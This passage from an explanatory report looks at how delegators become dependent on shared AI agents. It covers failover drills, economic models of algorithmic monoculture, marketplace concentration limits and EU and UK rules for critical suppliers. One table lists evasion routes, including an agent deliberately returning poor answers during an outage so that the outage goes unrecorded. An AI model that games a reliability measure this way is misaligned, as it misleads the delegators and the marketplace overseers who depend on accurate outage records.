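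These tests need a realistic number of simultaneous tasks. Pandey and Singh's first version worked almost perfectly with five simultaneous conversations, but with 100 it kept the right history only about 28% of the time. The software had mixed up the conversations, so a backup could receive facts from the wrong one. A small test would have missed this error, which in a real marketplace could reveal one firm's contract to another.

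Some drills should disable two providers together, because outages at different companies can overlap, as they did on 3 September 2026. The firm can use its dependency map to choose providers that share a cloud company or login service, then block that shared service instead of blocking each agent separately. Tauschek describes how several Cloudflare services failed in June 2025 because they relied on storage that went down with Google Cloud. The drill should also check that staff can still reach their instructions and switching controls while the shared service is blocked.

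When both agents are unavailable, people are the remaining backup, and they may be out of practice. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving some routine tasks to people so that they keep their skills. The firm could have each lawyer review a few contracts a month without AI, including some with known mistakes, and record the time taken and the mistakes missed. This would slow ordinary work a little but show how many contracts the lawyers could handle in an emergency.

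### An acceptance test for one firm

Suppose a large construction company sends 60 contracts an hour to its main AI agent for review. Twelve are critical and need review within an hour, and the other 48 can wait until the next day. The main agent can handle 100 of the company's contracts an hour, and the company has reserved capacity at a backup agent for 20 an hour.

In the first drill, the company blocks the main agent from 9 am to 1 pm. During that time 240 contracts arrive, 48 of them critical. If the switch takes 15 minutes, the backup has three and three-quarter hours to work and can review 75 contracts. That covers all the critical ones and 27 others, leaving 165 in the queue at 1 pm.

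The main agent then returns at half capacity for 30 minutes. Together the two agents review 35 contracts while 30 new ones arrive, so the queue falls to 160. Once the main agent is at full capacity, they review 120 an hour, which reduces the queue by 60 an hour and clears it in another two hours and 40 minutes. If the company stopped using the backup at 1 pm, clearing the queue would take four hours and 45 minutes instead of three hours and 10 minutes, so it has to keep the backup running to meet a four-hour limit.

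The company also cuts the connection during 20 test payments, after each payment goes through but before its confirmation arrives. In a second drill on another day, it blocks both agents for an hour and asks its lawyers to handle the critical contracts. Both drills include contracts with known answers, and a wrong review doesn't count as finished. The results below are invented.

| Measure | Threshold | Result | Passed? |
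|---|---|---|---|
| Critical contracts reviewed within an hour, with the main agent blocked | At least 46 of 48 | 47 | Yes |
| Time from the first failed request to the backup's first correct review | At most 15 minutes | 11 minutes | Yes |
| Time to clear the backlog after the main agent returns | At most 4 hours | 3 h 20 min | Yes |
| Requests to the backup in any hour, including retries | At most 22 | 21 | Yes |
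| Test payments made twice | None of 20 | 1 | No |
| Critical contracts reviewed by lawyers within an hour, with both agents blocked | At least 11 of 12 | 8 | No |

The system switched quickly and cleared the backlog on time, but the company should not accept it yet, because one repeated payment could cost more than a day's delay. The company needs to find out why the bank treated the repeated payment as new. Until it fixes the fault, a person should approve every payment during a switch. The company also needs more trained reviewers or longer deadlines for some critical contracts.

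After making these changes, the company should run both drills again, and repeat them whenever a provider changes a model or the dependency map shows a new shared layer. Even ten successful drills in a row would be limited evidence because, by the reasoning behind the rule of three, they would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

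## Set limits on concentration for a whole market

Even if every delegator maps its suppliers and tests a backup, the market may still depend too heavily on one agent. Each delegator gains from using the most reliable agent, while much of the extra harm from everyone failing together falls on others. VoxEU's *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* similarly argues that a bank doesn't take into account that becoming more like its rivals raises the risk of them all failing together. Banks may gain by copying one another, because governments are likely to rescue them if they all fail at once. Delegators have a milder version of this incentive, since a manager whose contracts are late has an easy excuse if every competitor's are late too.

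### What each delegator costs the others

Suppose 200 delegators each need one contract reviewed a day. They can share agent A, which fails on 0.5% of days, or each use a separate agent that fails independently on 1% of days. A failure costs a delegator £1,000, plus £10 for every other delegator whose agent fails that day, because they compete for the same emergency lawyers. This example ignores the £10 costs for delegators who use separate agents, because those agents rarely fail together.

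A delegator with a separate agent loses an average of £10 a day. If n delegators share A, each loses an average of 0.5% × (£1,000 + £10 × (n − 1)).

| What delegators know or pay | Delegators using A | Average daily cost to each of them | Total daily cost to all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doesn't exist | 0 | – | £2,000 |
| They see only failure records | 200 | £14.95 | £2,990 |
| They also see how many others use A | About 100 | About £10 | About £2,000 |
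| They also pay £2.50 a day to use A | 51 | £7.50, plus the charge | £1,872.50, if the charge is refunded to the group |

Delegators who see only the records all choose A and are worse off than if A didn't exist. If they can also see how many others use A, they stop joining once it costs as much as a separate agent, when crowding has cancelled the benefit of its reliability. The total cost is lowest with about 50 users. The 51st user adds £2.50 a day to the combined costs of the other 50 (0.5% × £10 × 50), and the charge makes the 51st user pay for that harm.

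### A better algorithm can lead to worse choices

Sharing an algorithm can also do harm when nothing fails. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled two firms that each hire one person from the same list of candidates. Each firm either ranks the candidates itself, independently of the other, or uses a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm but gives both the same ranking. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Total welfare is the combined value of the two people hired.

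Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0. In the Mallows model, one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan study, each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. If that factor is 2 for the firms' own rankings and 2.2 for the algorithm's, a firm puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60%. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

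| The firm uses | If the other firm uses its own ranking | If the other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own ranking | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| The shared algorithm | 6.41 | 6.19 |

The algorithm is the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, so both use it and get 6.19 each. They would have got 6.21 each if both had used their own rankings. Two independent rankings give the best candidate two chances of being noticed, so both firms miss that person 11.6% of the time, compared with 12.4% when they share the algorithm.

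Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that some algorithm more accurate than the firms' own rankings will have this effect, however accurate those rankings are, if two conditions hold. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in each must be worth more on average than that ranking's runner-up. The firm that hires second must also do better when the firm before it chose less accurately. Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, but not in every ranking model. In one common alternative, sharing a ranking makes no difference and each firm should use the most accurate one.

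The losses in their examples are small. With three firms and four candidates, the average value falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. In another example, sharing reduces total welfare by about 4%. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the firms, sharing it is an improvement. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

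The model applies to delegators who compete for something scarce, such as the freight companies whose agents all favoured the same haulier. It doesn't apply directly to contract review, because one firm getting an accurate review doesn't stop another from getting one.

### When everyone chooses the same backup

Spreading work across several agents doesn't prevent correlated failure if everyone spreads it in the same way. Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) showed this for banks in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*. A bank can lower its own risk by dividing its money among several kinds of asset. But if all banks choose the same mixture, losses that cause one bank to fail will cause the others to fail too.

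For example, take two banks and two independent assets. In any year, each asset has a 3% chance of losing 40% of its value and a 2% chance of losing 80%. A bank fails if it loses more than 25% of its money.

| | Each bank holds a different asset | Both banks split their money equally between the two |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given bank fails | 5% | 4.05% |
| Chance that both fail | 0.25% | 4.05% |

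Splitting protects a bank from a 40% fall in one asset, but an 80% fall in either asset makes both banks fail. Each bank is less likely to fail, but a joint failure is 16 times as likely. Keeping the banks different is better for the system if a joint failure does more than 2.5 times as much damage as a single failure. Beale and colleagues recommend that banks each diversify in a different way.

A marketplace could also limit how many delegators share the same primary and backup agents. If 1,000 delegators all use agent A with B as the backup, losing both stops all 1,000. Four equally good agents form six pairs, so if delegators were spread evenly across the pairs, losing any two agents would stop only about 167. However, losing both agents in at least one pair would become more likely, because six pairs would be in use instead of one.

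### The case for sharing one agent

The strongest recent defence of sharing an algorithm concerns decisions about people. Critics worry that if every employer uses the same algorithm, it can shut the same applicants out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that an applicant one firm turns down may still be the best one left when the next firm hires. If the number of jobs is fixed, sharing an algorithm doesn't change how many people go without one. If firms instead hire everyone above a fixed score, sharing does exclude more people, but only because firms fill more jobs when their algorithms differ.

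Hedden and Raghavan also reject the objections that monoculture leaves people too little control over their prospects and makes the system too easy to game. A shared algorithm can respond to new qualifications, and having many algorithms may mainly help people who can afford to send more applications. Discrimination may also be easier to find and remove in a single algorithm.

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of independent information more seriously, but give three reasons it may not count against monoculture. Separate algorithms make many of the same mistakes, so replacing them with one loses less information than Kleinberg and Raghavan's model assumes. Firms can profit by finding good candidates whom everyone else's algorithm overlooks. A single algorithm can also combine the separate ones. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, an algorithm that averaged every firm's estimates led to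 the best hires. Separate algorithms did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worse than both. Hedden and Raghavan admit that gathering everyone's information in one place may be impractical.

Hedden and Raghavan's argument about jobs doesn't extend to outages. Rejecting one applicant leaves a job open for another, but when the contract agent stops, no other client gets the reviews it would have done. Less useful work gets done in total, and the loss can grow if rival agents become overloaded and fail too. Hedden and Raghavan study settings that resemble hiring and leave fields such as medicine to future research. Their finding that even extreme monoculture is fairly benign in hiring is therefore no evidence that extreme dependence on one agent is safe.

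The argument from market forces partly applies to outages too. A provider has a reason to be independent of its rivals, because it can win their customers if it stays up while they are down. But the steel supplier that loses a day when the building firm can't sign has no say in which agent the firm uses. Combining several models in one agent could also help during an outage, provided the agent still works when one model is unavailable, but the software that combines them would remain a single point of failure.

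Sharing one well-defended agent can still be worthwhile, even though its failure affects every delegator at once. A large operator can afford engineers at night, security tests and a second data centre, while several small ones may not be able to. If A failed on only 0.3% of days in the earlier example, sharing it would cost each of the 200 delegators an average of £8.97 a day, less than the £10 for a separate agent.

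Extra agents can also make confidential data less safe. The building firm can still get its reviews as long as one agent is working, but an attacker who breaks into any of them can leak its contracts. If the firm sends every contract to five agents, and each independently has a 1% chance of a breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach is almost 5%. A firm that mainly fears leaks may reasonably prefer one secure agent and a backup that receives contracts only during an outage.

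The failure of a hub sometimes does little damage. Insurers pass some of their risks to reinsurers, and *A simulation of the insurance industry* cites a stress test by Park and Xie in which the failure of one big reinsurer did very limited damage to the American market. It also cites Cummins and Weiss, who are more cautious because reinsurers insure one another, which once nearly brought down the insurance system. The risk of sharing an agent likewise depends on who else relies on it, so a market-wide rule should consider which tasks would stop if the agent failed, not only its size.

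### What a marketplace operator can do

A marketplace operator can see which agents its delegators choose and can change the rules for choosing them. Each of the following measures has a drawback and leaves room for evasion.

| Measure | Main cost | How people could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Cap an agent's share of critical tasks | Some critical work goes to less reliable agents | Register one agent under several names, or label critical tasks as routine |
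| Send some work to newer agents | More mistakes while they build a record | Close an agent with a bad record and register it again as new |
| Rank backups by joint reliability | Years of data collection, because joint failures are rare | Return poor answers during an outage so that it doesn't count as one |
| Charge for concentration | Higher prices, based on an uncertain estimate of harm | Hire the agent directly, outside the marketplace |
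| Require disclosure of suppliers | Paperwork, and a list that would help an attacker | Give vague or outdated answers, or omit suppliers' own suppliers |

**A cap on critical tasks.** If A's rivals keep 30% headroom, they can absorb a 23% loss, so a cap of 20% leaves a small margin. Suppose A handles 600 of the market's 1,000 critical tasks a day and fails on 0.5% of days, while its rivals fail on 1%. A 20% cap would move 400 tasks to the rivals and cause an average of two more failures a day, but on A's worst day, 200 critical tasks would stop instead of 600. The cap should apply to the combined share of all agents that run on the same model, or an operator could evade it by offering one agent under several names. It should also take effect gradually, because moving 400 tasks in one day could overload the rivals.

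**Work for newer agents.** Hedden and Raghavan's own results support this measure. They modelled people who repeatedly choose between two options and learn an option's quality only by trying it. If everyone sees all the results and picks the option with the better record, a few unlucky results can make everyone abandon the better option permanently. Separate groups that don't share results are more likely, over a long enough period, to produce the evidence that identifies it. When agents' reputations are public, delegators resemble the group that shares all its results.

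A marketplace could reserve 50 routine reviews a day for five new agents and have experts check every review. After 30 days, each new agent would have 300 checked reviews. If all 300 were correct, its error rate would probably be below 1%. If new agents get 5% of reviews wrong and established agents get 1% wrong, the programme would cause two extra errors a day, which the experts should catch. The main expense would be paying the experts for their time.

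**A ranking of backups.** The marketplace can show each delegator the conditional failure rate of every possible backup. To keep A's customers from all choosing the same backup, it should list several in a different order for each delegator and remove any whose reserved capacity has run out.

The £2.50 concentration charge in the earlier example depends on knowing how much one delegator's failure costs the others. A real operator would have to estimate this from past outages, and the estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. Even a rough charge has an advantage over a cap, because delegators who gain most from A can keep using it. The operator could spend the revenue on reserved capacity at A's rivals, which would reduce the harm the charge is meant to cover.

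Agents could tell the marketplace in confidence which models, clouds and networks they use, and the marketplace could then warn delegators when two agents share a supplier. Confidentiality keeps the full list away from attackers and competitors. To catch false answers, the marketplace can compare outage times and run drills that block a supplier an agent did not list. Undisclosed shared facilities would still be hard to find without the right to inspect contracts.

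A marketplace may have little incentive to limit concentration. If it earns a commission on each task, capping its most popular agent could cost it money, and delegators who dislike a cap can move to a marketplace without one. The marketplace is also a hub, since an outage there could cut delegators off from every agent it lists. These are reasons for a regulator to set some of the rules.

### What financial regulators do now

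Finance has the most developed rules for suppliers that many companies depend on. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial institutions since January 2025. It lets three EU financial authorities designate technology suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. CNMV (2025), Spain's securities regulator, explains that the authorities began with registers in which institutions list their technology contracts, then assessed how critical each supplier was. This process resembles adding up how much delegators across a market rely on each agent.

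The authorities published a list of 19 critical suppliers on 18 November 2025. It includes the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Bloomberg, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered 'critical' tech providers to financial sector*. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) lists the criteria, which include a supplier's systemic importance, its role in essential activities and the availability of alternatives. The last criterion could identify a supplier like agent B in the earlier example, despite its small market share.

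No specialist AI developer is on the EU list. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials said such companies would probably meet the criteria in future but gave no timetable. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) also reported that DORA could eventually cover them. Marc Andries, who helps lead the oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining. A supplier can apply to be designated, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*, so they may not have to wait.

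Britain has a similar regime for critical third parties. The Treasury's first four designations, covering the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, took effect on 13 July 2026. It added five more companies on 17 November, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine is a specialist AI developer. Google and Microsoft do develop AI models, but the oversight covers only services that matter to the whole financial system, so it doesn't automatically extend to those models.

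| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Critical suppliers designated by early December 2026 | 19 | 9 |
| Specialist AI developers among them | None | None |
| Who oversees them | Three EU financial authorities, with national regulators | The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority |
| Who manages a bank's own reliance on a supplier | The bank | The bank |

Financial authorities have warned about this kind of dependence. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that reliance on a few AI providers could create risks for the whole financial system, especially if customers couldn't move quickly to others. That October the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*. The report proposed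 indicators for tracking reliance on AI suppliers and found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring it.

The warnings in 2026 were broader. In International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, was speaking about technology suppliers in general when she said that critical suppliers can create new forms of systemic risk as they become embedded in financial institutions. The European Banking Authority's *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies, cyber threats and private credit* (2026) lists external dependencies and emerging technologies among the main vulnerabilities of the EU financial system.

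*Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) covers the first annual review of incidents under DORA. *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes about one in five cyber incidents at euro-area banks to outside suppliers. These shares give some indication of how often suppliers cause incidents, but they don't show how many institutions each incident hit at the same time, which is what matters for correlated failure.

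Designation gives regulators a view of suppliers that no single bank has. Under DORA, they can demand information, inspect a supplier, recommend changes and, in some circumstances, impose fines. But the EU authorities planned to start with only about 30 supervisors for 19 suppliers, according to PayTechLaw. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, reported that regulators' control over cloud providers could be limited, even though the list includes some of their EU subsidiaries. Supervision in Europe would not have stopped the US order that took Fable 5 offline.

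The list can also miss a layer of suppliers. The EU authorities published it on the day of the network fault that kept some people off OpenAI's websites. *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, mentions outages that day and argues that some undesignated suppliers could also meet the criteria. It suggests regulators could reach suppliers further down the chain by examining how designated companies choose subcontractors.

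Neither regime caps a supplier's market share. Regulators accept that many banks will use the same few clouds, and try to make those clouds less likely to fail.

### Keep the hub and strengthen it

Finance has treated some of its hubs the same way. A clearing house stands between the buyer and seller of a financial contract, so that each has a claim on the clearing house instead of on the other. If a member can't pay, the clearing house uses that member's collateral and share of a common fund. If that isn't enough, it uses some of its own money and then the other members' shares. This stops a failure from passing directly from one member to another, but makes them all depend on the clearing house.

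International standards published in 2012 therefore require clearing houses that matter in several countries to hold enough to cover the failure of the two members that would cost them most in extreme but plausible conditions. They must also plan to restart critical computer systems within two hours of a disruption. Losses can still reach members who did nothing wrong. In September 2018, one trader's bets on electricity prices left Nasdaq's clearing house in Stockholm with a loss of about €114 million, and the other members' contributions to the common fund covered most of it.

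A regulator could set similar standards for an agent that many delegators use for critical work. The operator might have to restore service within two hours, send each update to a small group of customers first, and prove in regular drills that it can keep running after losing a data centre. It could also pay into a fund that compensates delegators after a failure. Compensation helps less here than in a clearing house, where a payment can settle the debt, because the building firm would still not have its contract review in time to sign.

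Regulators make the largest banks fund themselves with extra capital, shareholders' money that can absorb losses, equal to between 1% and 3.5% of their risk-adjusted assets. The percentage rises with the damage that a bank's failure would do. The extra capital makes failure less likely, and the rising percentage gives banks a reason not to grow more important. It also gives them a reason to look smaller when regulators measure them, and central-bank researchers have found that some banks shrink temporarily at the end of the year. A rule for AI agents should therefore use an agent's average share of critical work over the year, or its share on days that the operator can't predict.

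Spare computing capacity would be the nearest equivalent of extra capital. A bank's capital protects others even though the bank itself holds it, but the most popular agent's own spare computers would be no use if a faulty update or a government order stopped the agent. A surcharge on the market leader should therefore pay for spare capacity that its rivals control.
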